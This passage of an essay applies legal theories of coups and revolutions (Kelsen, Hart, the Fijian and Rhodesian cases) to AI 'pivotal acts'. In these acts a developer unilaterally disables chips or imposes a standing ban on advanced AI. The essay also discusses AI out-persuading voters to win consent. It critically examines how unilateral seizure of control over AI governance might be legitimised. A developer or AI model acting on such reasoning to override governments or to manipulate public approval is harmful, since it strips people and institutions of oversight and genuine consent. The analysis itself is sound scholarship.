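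The judges accepted that necessity would have covered whatever Bainimarama had to do to free the hostages and restore order. But the doctrine permits only temporary measures, and he would have had to return to the constitution afterwards. Since he meant to replace it, the court could recognise the government as lawful only if the government proved that a new legal order existed. The judges set a high standard of proof. The government had to show that it was in control without a rival, and that people obeyed it because they accepted it, not out of fear.

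The court wrote in its summary, which the NZ Herald printed, that there was "no question about control", but the government had produced no direct evidence that people truly acquiesced. Nearly all of its witnesses were officials. The judges gave little weight to the fact that tax clerks and land registrars had gone on working, since a coup hardly affects their jobs. People's silence was also very weak evidence of acquiescence, because the government had banned protests and told civil servants not to wear blue in support of democracy. A campaigner who asked people to stay at home for a day was questioned for two and a half hours.

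The judges also decided that a rival government need not have an army, and that it was enough for the elected politicians to be willing to come back. The court upheld the constitution. The interim government had promised in advance that, if it lost the case, it would work to restore the constitution.

The IACL-AIDC Blog's *Landmark and Limitations* (2019) notes that lawyers celebrate the decision, though some do not. *A Victory for Democracy* argues that the court left the military's administration able to stay in office. The judges had also declined to make respect for international human rights a condition of recognition. The interim prime minister did return as caretaker within weeks, and then won a general election. In 2006 Bainimarama took power again. The Court of Appeal ruled against him in 2009, and the next day the president abolished the constitution and dismissed the judges.

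Courts did not move steadily towards requiring popular acceptance. In Lesotho in the late 1980s, a judge considered Haynes's conditions but required only firm control and general obedience, even if people obeyed unwillingly. He recognised the new government and found that crowds had welcomed the coup. The army overthrew that government about four years after the coup, and the courts recognised its successor too.

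### Whether acceptance reaches back in time

After a coup in the Seychelles in 1977, a taxpayer refused to pay a tax that the new government had decreed. In 1981 the appeal judges ruled that he had to pay. One of them in effect applied Hume's backward projection, holding that once a coup government becomes legitimate, it is legitimate from its first day, because nobody can sensibly divide its rule into an unlawful part and a lawful part.

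A developer planning a pivotal act might find the rule encouraging, reasoning that if people will be grateful for the act in fifty years, it is perhaps already lawful.

In 1996 the Canadian government asked its highest court whether Quebec could secede unilaterally under Canadian or international law. One argument before the Supreme Court of Canada (1998) was that a secession that succeeded in practice would be lawful because it had succeeded. The court agreed that other countries might eventually recognise such a state, but it compared the seceding province to a squatter, who may come to own land if the true owner does nothing for long enough. The law can change to match a successful secession, but that does not mean the province had a right to secede unilaterally.

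The two rulings are compatible if we consider the purpose of each. The Seychelles judges had to decide what to do about four years of taxes, and undoing everything would have caused great confusion. They didn't need to hold that the plotters had a right to plot. Future courts might likewise leave a developer's ban on dangerous AI in place without accepting that the developer had a right to impose it. On the Canadian reasoning, a developer can't justify imposing the ban by pointing to approval that courts might give later, and they may never give it.

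### A strike under the old law

A single strike leaves courts and constitutions in place and gives judges no orders that they could treat as law. On Kelsen's account, nobody would have reason to presuppose a new basic norm, and on Hart's, every official would go on using the same rule of recognition. The strike would be an enormous crime against property in every country where chips stopped working, and the team could expect prosecution in whichever country caught them.

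The team might plead necessity, but this would be an ordinary defendant's claim to have broken the law to prevent something worse. The necessity that the Fijian judges discussed applies to people who already control a state and face a crisis that its constitution did not foresee. Even if a jury acquitted the team, it would do so under the old law, which would confirm that the old law still applied.

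### Losing the power to decide one matter

The standing ban is a harder case because it takes only one decision away from governments, whereas Obote and Bainimarama wanted the whole state. But a partial takeover can still count as a coup. Kelsen's definition of revolution covers unlawfully changing a constitution as well as replacing it, and the Fijian judges favoured a similar definition by the legal scholar Brookfield. If a constitution lets parliament legislate on everything, and parliament can no longer legislate on AI, somebody has changed the constitution in practice. A parliament that joins the European Union also gives up some decisions, but it does so by its own vote and can leave.

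Kelsen gives an odd reason to doubt that the developer's ban has become law. He thinks a rule commanding what must happen anyway by a law of nature would be meaningless, and that nobody would regard it as valid. By that reasoning, a ban that made large AI projects physically impossible would not be a legal rule. But people could still try to build them, and the system would stop them, so the ban would forbid trying. It would then resemble the orders of a robber band, which Kelsen discusses elsewhere in his *Pure Theory of Law*. A band's commands aren't law while a stronger order competes with them, but a band that rules a territory and keeps all rivals out may come to count as a state. He mentions the pirate states of North Africa. The developer would be stronger than any state on one matter, but would not rule any territory.

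Hart's account gives a clearer answer because it depends on how officials behave, which we can imagine observing. Suppose a hospital loses its computers to the ban and sues. At first the judge applies the ordinary law of property and awards damages, which the developer never pays. She sees the ban as a wrong that she can't stop. Twenty years later, the health ministry checks the developer's published limits before it approves any purchase, and another judge dismisses a similar claim because the hospital should have known the rule. By then the officials are treating the developer's word as a standard for what counts as law. They have created a new legal order for AI inside the old one, through small adjustments that perhaps nobody noticed. The Rhodesian judges made the same change in about three years.

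Officials can also adapt without accepting the seizure of power as law. Lord Pearce, dissenting in the Rhodesian case, argued that courts may give effect to an unlawful ruler's acts when the country needs them to run in an orderly way, provided those acts don't impair constitutional rights or help the usurpation. The Fijian judges adopted his principle. Under it, a court could release a company from a contract to supply chips that the developer had disabled, without accepting that the developer was entitled to disable them.

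Lindahl, whose account of founding acts Loughlin borrows, uses the term *a-legal* for conduct in the period before the officials settle. *Fault Lines of Globalization* (2013) applies it to conduct that doesn't simply break a legal order's rules but challenges how that order separates legal from illegal. A shoplifter who accepts that the shop owns the goods acts illegally but not a-legally. The black students who sat down at whites-only lunch counters in North Carolina in 1960 were trespassing, in the owners' view, but they were disputing the owners' right to say who belonged there. The term doesn't imply approval, and a usurper's act can be a-legal too. In the case of AI, the single strike is mostly illegal, since the developer doesn't claim any authority. The standing ban is a-legal, because the developer denies that governments decide what is permitted.

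Lindahl's word explains why a prosecutor and a supporter of the ban would talk past each other about authority, but it doesn't settle who is right.

### How the standing ban would fare in Fiji

If a court applied the Fijian test to a developer seeking recognition of its ban, the developer would have to prove that it had control and that it had no rival. Control would be much easier to prove. Any government ready to take back the power to decide about AI would count as a rival, even if it had no means of doing so. Lord Reid would require governments to be taking steps to regain control, but one or two doing so would be enough in their own courts.

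A defender could reply that the developer and the governments are not rivals because they have the final say on different matters. The Privy Council rejected a similar argument that Britain and Rhodesia had divided sovereignty between them. Its reasons mainly concerned British constitutional law, but it added that any transfer of part of Britain's sovereignty would have to clearly separate what was granted from what was kept. MIRI's drafters had trouble drawing a clear line of this kind around AI.

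Most people would go on shopping, paying taxes and getting married under the ban. People in Fiji did the same, and the court refused to treat it as acceptance. The judges considered seven months too short but thought that longer rule makes acceptance more likely, so a ban that lasted for decades would stand a better chance. Unlike Bainimarama, the developer would not need to forbid meetings or criticism. If people were free to denounce the ban and most of them supported it, that would be much better evidence of acceptance than any Fijian official could offer. Elections also count heavily under the test, and a popular vote on the ban might be the obvious way to prove acceptance.

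The doctrine of necessity would not help the developer for long, because it stops applying when the crisis ends. The standing ban also fails Schmitt's test of whether emergency power is limited to a specific task and term.

There is also no world court that could decide the matter for everybody. Judges in each country would apply their own constitution, so the ban might be law in one country and a continuing crime in another. If governments disagreed about it for long, the result would roughly resemble the Rhodesian divorce.

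Courts in the member states could readily accept the coalition ban, because their governments would have joined by the ordinary procedure for treaties. But under the law of treaties, an agreement doesn't bind a state that hasn't consented to it. A court in a non-member state would treat an attack on the state's data centres as foreign force that left its constitution unchanged. If the state later signed because the coalition had threatened to attack it, the treaty might be void. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) voids any treaty obtained by a threat of force that breaches the United Nations Charter. The coalition would answer that its threats were lawful, perhaps because the Security Council had approved them. The rule is still close to the Fijian one, because under both, agreement given out of fear doesn't count.

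### Existing and rightful

The obvious complaint about all of this is that effectiveness shows only that somebody rules. It can't show that they should.

Kelsen would agree with this complaint, which is really against Chief Justice Munir. Kelsen explains what a lawyer assumes if she treats a regime's orders as law, but he doesn't tell her to make that assumption. Munir and his colleagues had to choose whose orders to enforce, and they presented their decision as if the facts left them no choice. A judge's ruling that a coup has succeeded may help it succeed. Fieldsend wrote that "nothing can encourage instability more" than for revolutionaries to know that judges will support them once they win.

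Adding acceptance improves the test but doesn't fully answer the complaint. The Fijian judges noted that Haynes's fourth condition, that a regime must not be oppressive, concerns legitimacy rather than legality, and thought he may have gone too far in including it. Their own test concerned legality, so a government could pass it and still be unjust, for example by mistreating a minority with everyone else's approval. Acceptance also depends on what people know. If the developer had greatly exaggerated the danger, or been wrong about it, people might sincerely accept the ban for a century, and no court applying the Fijian test would find anything wrong.

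Hume's reply to the complaint is stronger than Kelsen's. He would say that if a government needed a rightful beginning to be legitimate, nearly every state, past or present, would be a usurper. Most of us think we have some duty to obey the law in, say, France, so a bad beginning can't be decisive. A developer could add that its beginning would be gentler than most conquests.

But Hume's argument depends on what happened after the conquests. Since Hugh Capet took the throne in 987, the French have overthrown several kings and rewritten their constitution many times, and they can vote out the present government. France is entitled to obedience for those reasons, not because Capet took the throne. Hume himself thought, much as Arendt did later, that rulers ultimately depend on opinion, and French rulers who lost it have tended to lose power. The developer's machines don't depend on anyone's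 opinion, so if they lasted a long time, that would show only that they were reliable.

Kant's reason for obedience doesn't easily apply to the standing ban either. He wanted people to obey a successful usurper because the usurper's government gave them common laws and judges, without which they would settle disputes by force. The ban provides neither, and the governments it overrides already provide both. A Kantian could still argue that extinction would destroy every legal order, so whoever prevents it protects what makes all law possible. That is a serious reason not to sabotage the ban, but a much weaker reason for a judge to treat the developer's word as law, since she could leave the ban alone and keep awarding damages to the hospital.

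## What could make the act legitimate afterward

A court can treat a new regime's orders as law without deciding whether the regime has any right to rule. Defenders of someone who acted without authority usually want to claim that right as well as legal recognition. They tend to appeal to one of five things: the public approved, an existing institution approved, the results were good, the actor submitted to judgment, or the actor gave up the power.

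Approval after the fact can legitimise an act without authorising the actor to do more. If a friend buys a van in your name without your permission, the common law of agency lets you adopt the purchase later, and then generally treats her as if you had authorised her from the start. Your adoption doesn't bind you if you didn't know the important facts, such as the price, and it covers only the van. Your friend needs separate permission to keep your bank card and go on buying things. In the same way, someone could be glad that a developer disabled the world's advanced chips and still refuse to let it run a standing ban.

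### Popular approval

Under the Articles of Confederation, the first constitution of the United States, an amendment needed the agreement of Congress and every state legislature. In February 1787 Congress called a convention for the "sole and express purpose" of revising the Articles. The delegates wrote a new constitution instead, and declared that it would take effect once conventions in nine of the thirteen states approved it.

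In *Federalist No. 40*, Madison defends the Convention's delegates to the voters of New York. He mostly argues that they kept to their commission, because Congress had asked for a government adequate to the country's needs, and that end mattered more than the instruction to revise. He admits that they departed from it in one respect, by letting the people of nine states bring the plan into force without the consent of all thirteen legislatures. He thinks this is the most plausible objection, but says the plan's opponents had hardly raised it. He also thinks it absurd to let one state decide the fate of twelve, apparently with Rhode Island in mind, which had blocked a national import duty a few years earlier.

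He also argues that the delegates had exercised no power, because they could only advise and their constitution had no force until the people approved it. A whole people can't spontaneously act together, he says, so somebody has to start with "informal and unauthorized propositions". Rejection by the people would destroy the plan for ever, while their approval would "blot out antecedent errors and irregularities".

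A defender of pivotal acts could borrow much of this, since both cases involve an emergency, a rule that lets one holdout block everybody, and an irregular beginning that the public can put right. But the argument about advice doesn't carry over. The delegates made a proposal, then went home and waited for an answer, whereas a developer's act of disabling the world's chips takes effect before anyone can reply.

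The Americans could also reject the Constitution, and some did. Massachusetts approved it by 187 votes to 168 and New York by 30 to 27. North Carolina stayed out until November 1789. Rhode Island's voters rejected it by more than ten to one in 1788, in a vote that most supporters of the plan boycotted, and the state joined only in May 1790, by 34 to 32. By then the US Senate had voted to cut off trade with Rhode Island, so the state had little freedom left to refuse. Most adults in every state had no vote.

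The French vote of 1800 looked much more decisive. The historian Malcolm Crook describes how Sieyès, by then one of the five Directors who governed France, plotted to replace its constitution. He needed a general to keep order while he did it. His first choice died in battle, so he turned to Napoleon Bonaparte, who had just come home from Egypt without permission. In November 1799 soldiers cleared the lower chamber, and some of its members then approved a provisional government. Sieyès wanted to make Bonaparte a figurehead called the "Grand Elector". Bonaparte refused, became First Consul for ten years, and left Sieyès to run the new Senate.

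Bonaparte then asked the people to approve the new constitution. His brother Lucien, the interior minister, announced about three million votes in favour and 1,562 against. In 1972 the historian Claude Langlois showed that the real number in favour was roughly 1.5 million. The fraud seems to have hidden indifference more than opposition, since most men who could vote stayed at home.

Even an honest count would have proved little. Rabnett's *Support for Napoleon's Empire* explains that voters signed an open register under yes or no, so the police could see who had opposed the government and harass them. Voters could not accept one part of the constitution and reject another. Nobody had told them what would happen if the noes won, including whether the conspirators would restore the Directory. The government had put the constitution into force in December, weeks before it announced the result.

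### What valid later consent needs

The two votes suggest four conditions for later consent to count. People need a real option to refuse, as North Carolina had. They need information from sources other than the person asking for approval. Madison's complaint that hostile publications had "swarmed" against the convention suggests that Americans had this. People also need to be free from pressure, and someone other than the actor should design the procedure. The Americans met this last condition only moderately well, because the Philadelphia delegates chose the nine-state threshold themselves. But state governments organised the elections, and the votes were not counted by a brother of the person seeking approval.

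These conditions are stricter than the Fijian judges' test, which a government could pass without consulting the public. A developer enforcing a standing ban would have trouble meeting each of the four.

The option to refuse is the most awkward, because a refusal may restore the danger. Suppose the developer holds a worldwide vote and sincerely promises to switch its system off if most people say no. A voter who resents the developer but expects other companies to build a lethal AI within a year has to vote yes if she wants to live, so she arguably has no choice.

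That objection would also rule out consent that we normally accept. A patient who agrees to surgery because she will otherwise die still gives valid consent, since the surgeon didn't cause her illness. A robber who says "your money or your life" gets no valid consent, because he is the danger. If the threat comes from other companies, the developer is more like the surgeon, but one who has locked every other doctor out of the hospital. Voters would have to choose between this developer and no protection, because the developer's own act would have removed the other options. If the developer had also helped to start the race for powerful AI, it would look a little more like the robber.

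### Persuasion by the actor's own AI

A developer able to perform a pivotal act would have very capable AI, which could talk to people while they decided about the ban. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) gives some idea of how this might influence their decision. The team, mostly from the University of Oxford and the British government's AI Security Institute, ran four experiments comprising 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

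In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with either an AI or a human, and rated it again. In the first experiment, where conversations lasted about 14 minutes, AI moved people 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did and 5.6 points further than the winners of a persuasion tournament. It beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters included four world champions, had picked the topics, and had each spent about eight paid hours preparing. In a later experiment, AI beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points.

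In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by nearly 7 pence, while AI increased it by 21 pence.

The AI's advantage apparently came from the quantity of text it produced. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, whereas elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it was only as persuasive as debaters who had practised against it. Persuaders who made more factual claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false. So a voter who felt well informed after talking to the developer's AI would have little reason to trust that feeling.

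The AI's average effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, by which time the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The difference in donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. A vote at the end of a short campaign might therefore mostly reflect what the AI had said that month. Several votes over a number of years would be better evidence, unless the developer's AI kept talking to people throughout. The participants were paid volunteers chatting with strangers, so the results don't show how far an AI could shift a real vote on a ban, where people might be more suspicious or refuse to talk to it.

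Hackenburg and colleagues point out that whoever builds persuasive systems could gain power, because the builder can decide which positions its models will argue for. The ban's opponents might still have models of their own. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes an earlier project with nearly 77,000 British participants, in which very small models could learn to persuade as well as huge ones. A ban on large chip clusters would not affect such models. But the developer decides what the ban covers and could extend it to small models on the ground that persuasive AI is dangerous. Even if the developer were right about the danger, it would be taking away its critics' models just before the vote.

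An election authority could reduce the problem by forbidding the developer's AI to campaign or by limiting it to human speed, but only if the developer obeyed the authority.

### Approval by existing institutions

When the American Civil War began in April 1861, Congress was not in session. President Lincoln called up the militia and summoned Congress for 4 July. Before it met, he blockaded Southern ports and enlarged the regular army and navy, although the Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies. He also let his generals suspend habeas corpus, the right of prisoners to have a court examine their detention. When Congress met, he told it that the military measures, "whether strictly legal or not", had met a public necessity, and that he trusted it to ratify them.

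On 6 August 1861, in an act about soldiers' pay, Congress approved Lincoln's orders on the army, navy and militia as if it had authorised them in advance. It did not approve his suspension of habeas corpus. The Senate had debated a resolution that would have covered the suspension but never passed it, and Congress gave Lincoln clear power to suspend habeas corpus only in March 1863. The omission is good evidence that the approval was genuine, since a Congress that merely did what it was told would have approved everything.

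Yet the members had little room to refuse the part they did approve. The Union had lost the Battle of Bull Run about two weeks earlier, and declaring the new regiments unlawful would have sent home men who were defending Washington. Refusing would have restored the danger, as it would with a standing ban, but the approval still had value because Congress could cut off money, impeach the president or wait for the next election. A parliament that approved a standing ban would have no comparable hold over the developer.

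Congress's approval also came from one side of the war, because most members from the seceding states had left. In 1863 the Supreme Court upheld the blockade by five votes to four. The majority thought that Lincoln had not needed Congress's approval, but that the act of 1861 would have cured any defect. The dissenters said that Congress couldn't make the early seizures of ships lawful afterwards, since the owners had rights of their own. They had a point, because an institution can waive its own complaint more easily than other people's.

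NATO's war over Kosovo is closer to the coalition ban. In March 1999 the alliance began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its forces from attacking Kosovo's Albanian majority. The UN Security Council had not authorised the bombing, and Russia would have vetoed any attempt to do so. Two days later Russia asked the Council to condemn the bombing and lost by twelve votes to three. In June, after the bombing ended, the Council put Kosovo under UN administration but did not declare the war lawful.

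The following year, the Independent International Commission on Kosovo called the intervention "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the Council had not approved it, but the commission considered it legitimate because diplomatic options had run out and the war freed most of Kosovo's people from a long oppression. In the terms used for pivotal acts, these are reasons for calling the war *justified*. They bear on whether NATO was right to fight in 1999, but they don't show that NATO may decide when to bomb another country. In April 2000 the Group of 77, then 133 mostly developing countries, rejected any "so-called right" of humanitarian intervention. Its members could consistently reject that right and still be glad that the Kosovars had been freed.

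Similarly, governments could decide some questions about a pivotal act but not others. They control their own prosecutors and prisons, so a parliament's amnesty for the developer's staff would be a real decision, because it could also have refused. The parliament would have no such control over the standing ban, so a vote to approve the ban would only express an opinion. It also could not forgive the developer on behalf of another country.

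### Good results

A defender may say that none of this matters if the act saves everyone. The philosopher Bernard Williams took this kind of thought seriously. His 1976 paper "Moral Luck" describes a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Tahiti. When he leaves, nobody can know whether he will become a great artist. Williams thinks that only success could justify the choice, and that the painter cannot show in advance that it is justified.

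Williams also distinguishes two ways to fail. If an injury on the voyage stops the painter from working again, the project ends without anyone learning whether he was right to try it. If he arrives and turns out to have no great gift, he was wrong to try it. A developer could likewise fail because of a power cut, from which we would learn little about the project, or because its AI attacked everyone, which would show that the project was mistaken.

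Williams thinks that even if the painter succeeds, his family can still justly reproach him, since a justification he can accept for himself need not satisfy the people he hurt. The developer is better placed than the painter, because it also saves the people it overrides. But benefiting from a wrong doesn't always cancel it. If a trustee secretly bets your savings on a horse and the horse wins, you are richer, but you still have good reason to replace him.

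Napoleon's career is a harsher test of the idea that success gives someone the right to rule. Crook argues that his position ultimately depended on winning abroad. In June 1800, a few months after the plebiscite, the Austrians nearly beat him at Marengo in northern Italy. General Desaix turned the battle and was killed, and Bonaparte took the credit in a dispatch. "To lie like a bulletin" became a popular expression. Most people at home could learn how the war was going only from Bonaparte, whose power depended on it. A ruler who relies on victories also has to keep winning them, and when Napoleon left power in 1815, France was smaller than when he took it.

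The standing ban, like Schmitt's restrainer, has a worse problem: its success removes the evidence that it was needed. Similarly, before 1 January 2000, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing computers that might misread the date. Very little went wrong, and people still argue about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or were mostly unnecessary. They can at least compare countries that did a lot of work with countries that did little, but a worldwide ban leaves no country to compare with.

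A defender might answer that people often accept an authority because of its record, without following its reasoning. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers a version of this answer from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. A ban on something that might kill us seems to meet that condition. But people have to be able to judge the record for themselves, and Rost argues that they couldn't do this with an AI far more capable than any human, since it would change the conditions they need for a comparison and could influence the measures they use. His example is a superintelligence that governs within constitutional limits and sincerely tries to do its job, which is much more than a standing ban guarantees. He also cites the philosopher David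 Estlund, who argues that knowing best doesn't give anyone the authority to rule. Arendt would go further, since on her view results can justify force but never make it legitimate.

The act might destroy the systems that investigators would most want to examine, but some evidence would survive if people collected it beforehand. Investigators could use test results from the most dangerous systems, or a rival laboratory's plans, to show that the danger was real, provided somebody other than the developer had kept copies. A developer that wanted a fair hearing would therefore have to trust outsiders with the evidence before acting, and those outsiders could stop the act.

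### Submission to judgment

In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), the law professor Oren Gross proposed a way for officials to act illegally in an emergency without weakening the law. An official who believes the country can't survive if the rules are followed may break them, but must say so openly. The public then decides, directly or through its institutions, whether to punish the official or approve the act. Gross agrees with Schmitt that general rules can fail in an emergency. He wants to prevent emergency powers from becoming part of ordinary law, which happens when lawyers stretch the rules to cover the emergency.

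In this model, ratification comes only after the act, so the official has to act without knowing whether it will be granted. Gross regards this uncertainty as an advantage because it makes breaking the law riskier for the official.

Andrew Jackson's conduct as the American general in New Orleans shows how this can work. He put the city under martial law in December 1814, defeated the British there in January, and kept martial law in place for another two months. When a state legislator criticised him in a newspaper, Jackson had the man arrested. A federal judge, Dominick Hall, ordered the legislator's release, so Jackson arrested the judge too and expelled him from the city. After news of the peace treaty arrived, Hall came back and fined Jackson $1,000 for contempt of court. Jackson paid, and in 1844 Congress refunded the fine with interest.

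Jackson's payment is impressive, but how the refund was later used should worry anyone who likes the model. In 1863 Lincoln defended the military arrest of a politician who had spoken against the war by recounting Jackson's story, including the refund, as evidence that such arrests do no lasting harm to liberty. Congress had forgiven one man for something long past, and Lincoln used that forgiveness to defend a similar act. Keeping the act and the approval separate doesn't stop people from treating the approval as permission for the next act.

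Gross wrote about public officials, and his model suits a developer badly. Uncertainty about punishment is supposed to make people hesitate, but someone who believes that everyone will otherwise die won't be deterred by the prospect of prison. That prospect would mainly deter people with doubts, whom we might prefer to have in charge. Jackson answered to institutions of the country he had defended, whereas the people a pivotal act overrides live everywhere. A jury in the developer's own country might readily acquit it of disabling foreign computers, particularly if the strike had crippled the country's rivals.

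The team behind a single strike could still surrender, publish what it did and stand trial. That would not make the strike legal, but it would give other people a chance to respond. A developer running a standing ban can't properly stand trial while it keeps the system, because it could ignore the sentence. Hall could fine Jackson because martial law had ended. The developer would likewise have to hand over control before the trial started, and an acquittal for the original act would not entitle it to get the system back.

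### Giving up the power

In 458 BC the Romans made Cincinnatus dictator to deal with a military crisis. He ended it within sixteen days and immediately resigned. Rost argues that such men gave power back partly because their advantage over everyone else was limited. They also lived among people who expected them to resign and could make them suffer if they didn't. These conditions would not restrain an AI far more capable than its overseers. This suggests they would hardly restrain the people such an AI obeyed either.

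Sulla also resigned his dictatorship, after he had marched on Rome with his army, published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill for a reward, and rewritten the constitution to strengthen the Senate. Few Romans concluded that the killings had been rightful. Politicians reversed important parts of his constitution within about a decade, and Caesar is said to have remarked that Sulla didn't know his political alphabet if he gave up a dictatorship. Resigning can't legitimate what a person did with power, but it can end the wrong of holding on to it, and it lets others judge the past without fearing the person they are judging.

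A promise to resign does much less to make the act legitimate than actually resigning. Bonaparte's ten-year term became a term for life in 1802, with the Senate's approval and another plebiscite. Crook thinks this vote showed more solid support than the one in 1800, although people had little choice but to accept what had already happened. A promise to hand over the system after a long reflection would be weaker still, because it has no date.

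The developer also may not be able to give up power as safely as Cincinnatus, who resigned once the enemy was gone and the consuls could take over again. If the developer turns its system off, people may start building dangerous AI the next day. It could instead hand the system to an elected body, as the German socialists did with their power in 1919. But the system would work whether or not voters supported it, so the handover would have to include a way to switch it off.

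Leaving office would not be enough either. Cincinnatus could hardly have retaken Rome from his farm by himself, but a developer that kept a copy of the AI could take back control whenever it disliked what its successors were doing. Everybody would know this, and the successors might govern accordingly. Giving up power would therefore mean giving up the AI and letting outsiders check that no copies remained. They probably could not be sure, since copies of software are easy to hide.

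The fiduciary view that Rost discusses makes legitimacy easier for the developer to establish. On this view, a ruler can be a kind of guardian whom the governed never chose, as long as it acts in their interest and they can revoke the arrangement. Children don't choose their guardians, yet we don't usually consider those guardians usurpers. So a standing ban imposed without consent could perhaps become legitimate later if people gained a real power to end it, and its defender would have to accept that they might do so.

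### Promises made in advance

The judges could assess the act more easily if the developer had said beforehand what it would and wouldn't do. The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy sketched such commitments for a project that can build an aligned superintelligence but can't organise a multinational project. She was responding to the complaint that the usual talk of pivotal acts sounds hostile to everyone outside the project.

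Her most important rule is that nobody should predictably regret having supported the project or having failed to oppose it. The project would also obey international law, and local law where the two are consistent. It would compensate economies it disrupted, and not upset the balance of military power except to prevent massive violations of international law and human rights. It would use superhuman persuasion only to argue validly for valid conclusions, and never against the interests of the person it was talking to. She also describes space colonies open to most people, and makes a separate exception to the law for some mistreated prisoners who want to go there.

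The most relevant exception allows the project to break any law, but only as far as is absolutely necessary to prevent a catastrophe at least comparable to a nuclear war. Her example is a laboratory that is about to build an AI that would kill millions. If the project can't persuade the laboratory to stop, or get the authorities to act in time, it may sabotage the laboratory.

This standard would be useful to later judges because the developer could not change it after the event, and anyone could hold the developer to its own words. Some parts are also easy to check. Investigators could find out whether the developer warned the authorities, how long they had to respond, and whether the developer stopped once it had dealt with the laboratory. They would also need to check its AI's conversations for false claims, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that accuracy varied widely between the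 models they tested, and that some were much less accurate than the human persuaders.

Other parts would need evidence that a successful act destroys. To decide whether sabotage was absolutely necessary, the judges have to know what the laboratory's AI would have done. They may also disagree about whose interests the persuasion served. One reader asked Kosoy about a North Korean soldier whom the AI could persuade either to flee to the West and live as a poor migrant or to stay loyal and raise his children under the dictatorship. She had no definition ready. Another reader pointed out that a project could follow her main rule and still punish people for not having supported it. She agreed and said the project should make no threats.

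Even with these gaps, her standard does not support the standing ban. A developer that disables one laboratory because there is no time to call the authorities is responding to a particular emergency. A ban that lasts for years leaves time to call them, so the developer could no longer say that it must act alone. If it could treat every day as a new emergency because somebody could always start building, the exception would cover everything, and the promise to obey the law would no longer limit the developer.

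The main rule counts against the ban as well. A government that could have stopped the project might trust it, do nothing, and then find that it has permanently lost its say over AI. Some governments would think survival well worth that loss, but others would regret their trust, and the developer could have predicted that regret. A single strike against a rival laboratory, followed by surrender, might be defensible as going only as far as necessary. A strike on every advanced chip in the world would be much harder to defend that way.

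Kosoy's commitments also rest on the very demanding assumption that the project knows its AI is aligned. She expected to have detailed mathematical theory as evidence. Judges would presumably want to see that theory, and to have people outside the project who could follow it.

### Approving the act without keeping the actor

People can judge a past act once, but continued rule needs renewed approval because people change their minds and new generations grow up. Congress approved Lincoln's military orders in 1861 and did not have to vote on them again. That approval gave him no claim to stay in office if the voters chose someone else. In August 1864, when he expected to lose the presidential election, he wrote a private memorandum promising to cooperate with the winner and had his cabinet sign the back without reading it.

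A developer that wanted valid consent would therefore have to let people decide separately about its past act and its future role. For the past act, people could punish its staff, pardon them or thank them. For the future, they would decide whether the ban should continue and, if so, who should run it. Separating the ban from the choice of who runs it removes part of the difficulty about refusal. Voters could dismiss the developer without lifting the ban, so the woman who expected a lethal AI within a year would no longer have to accept a ruler she resents to survive.

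This works only if somebody else can run the system, so a developer that designs it to obey only the developer has ruled this out. It also doesn't settle the harder case, familiar from the long reflection, in which voters choose to lift the ban altogether. A developer that overruled them might still be right to keep enforcing the ban, but it couldn't cite any earlier vote as consent. It would have to justify the ban entirely by the size of the danger, to people who had considered the danger and disagreed.
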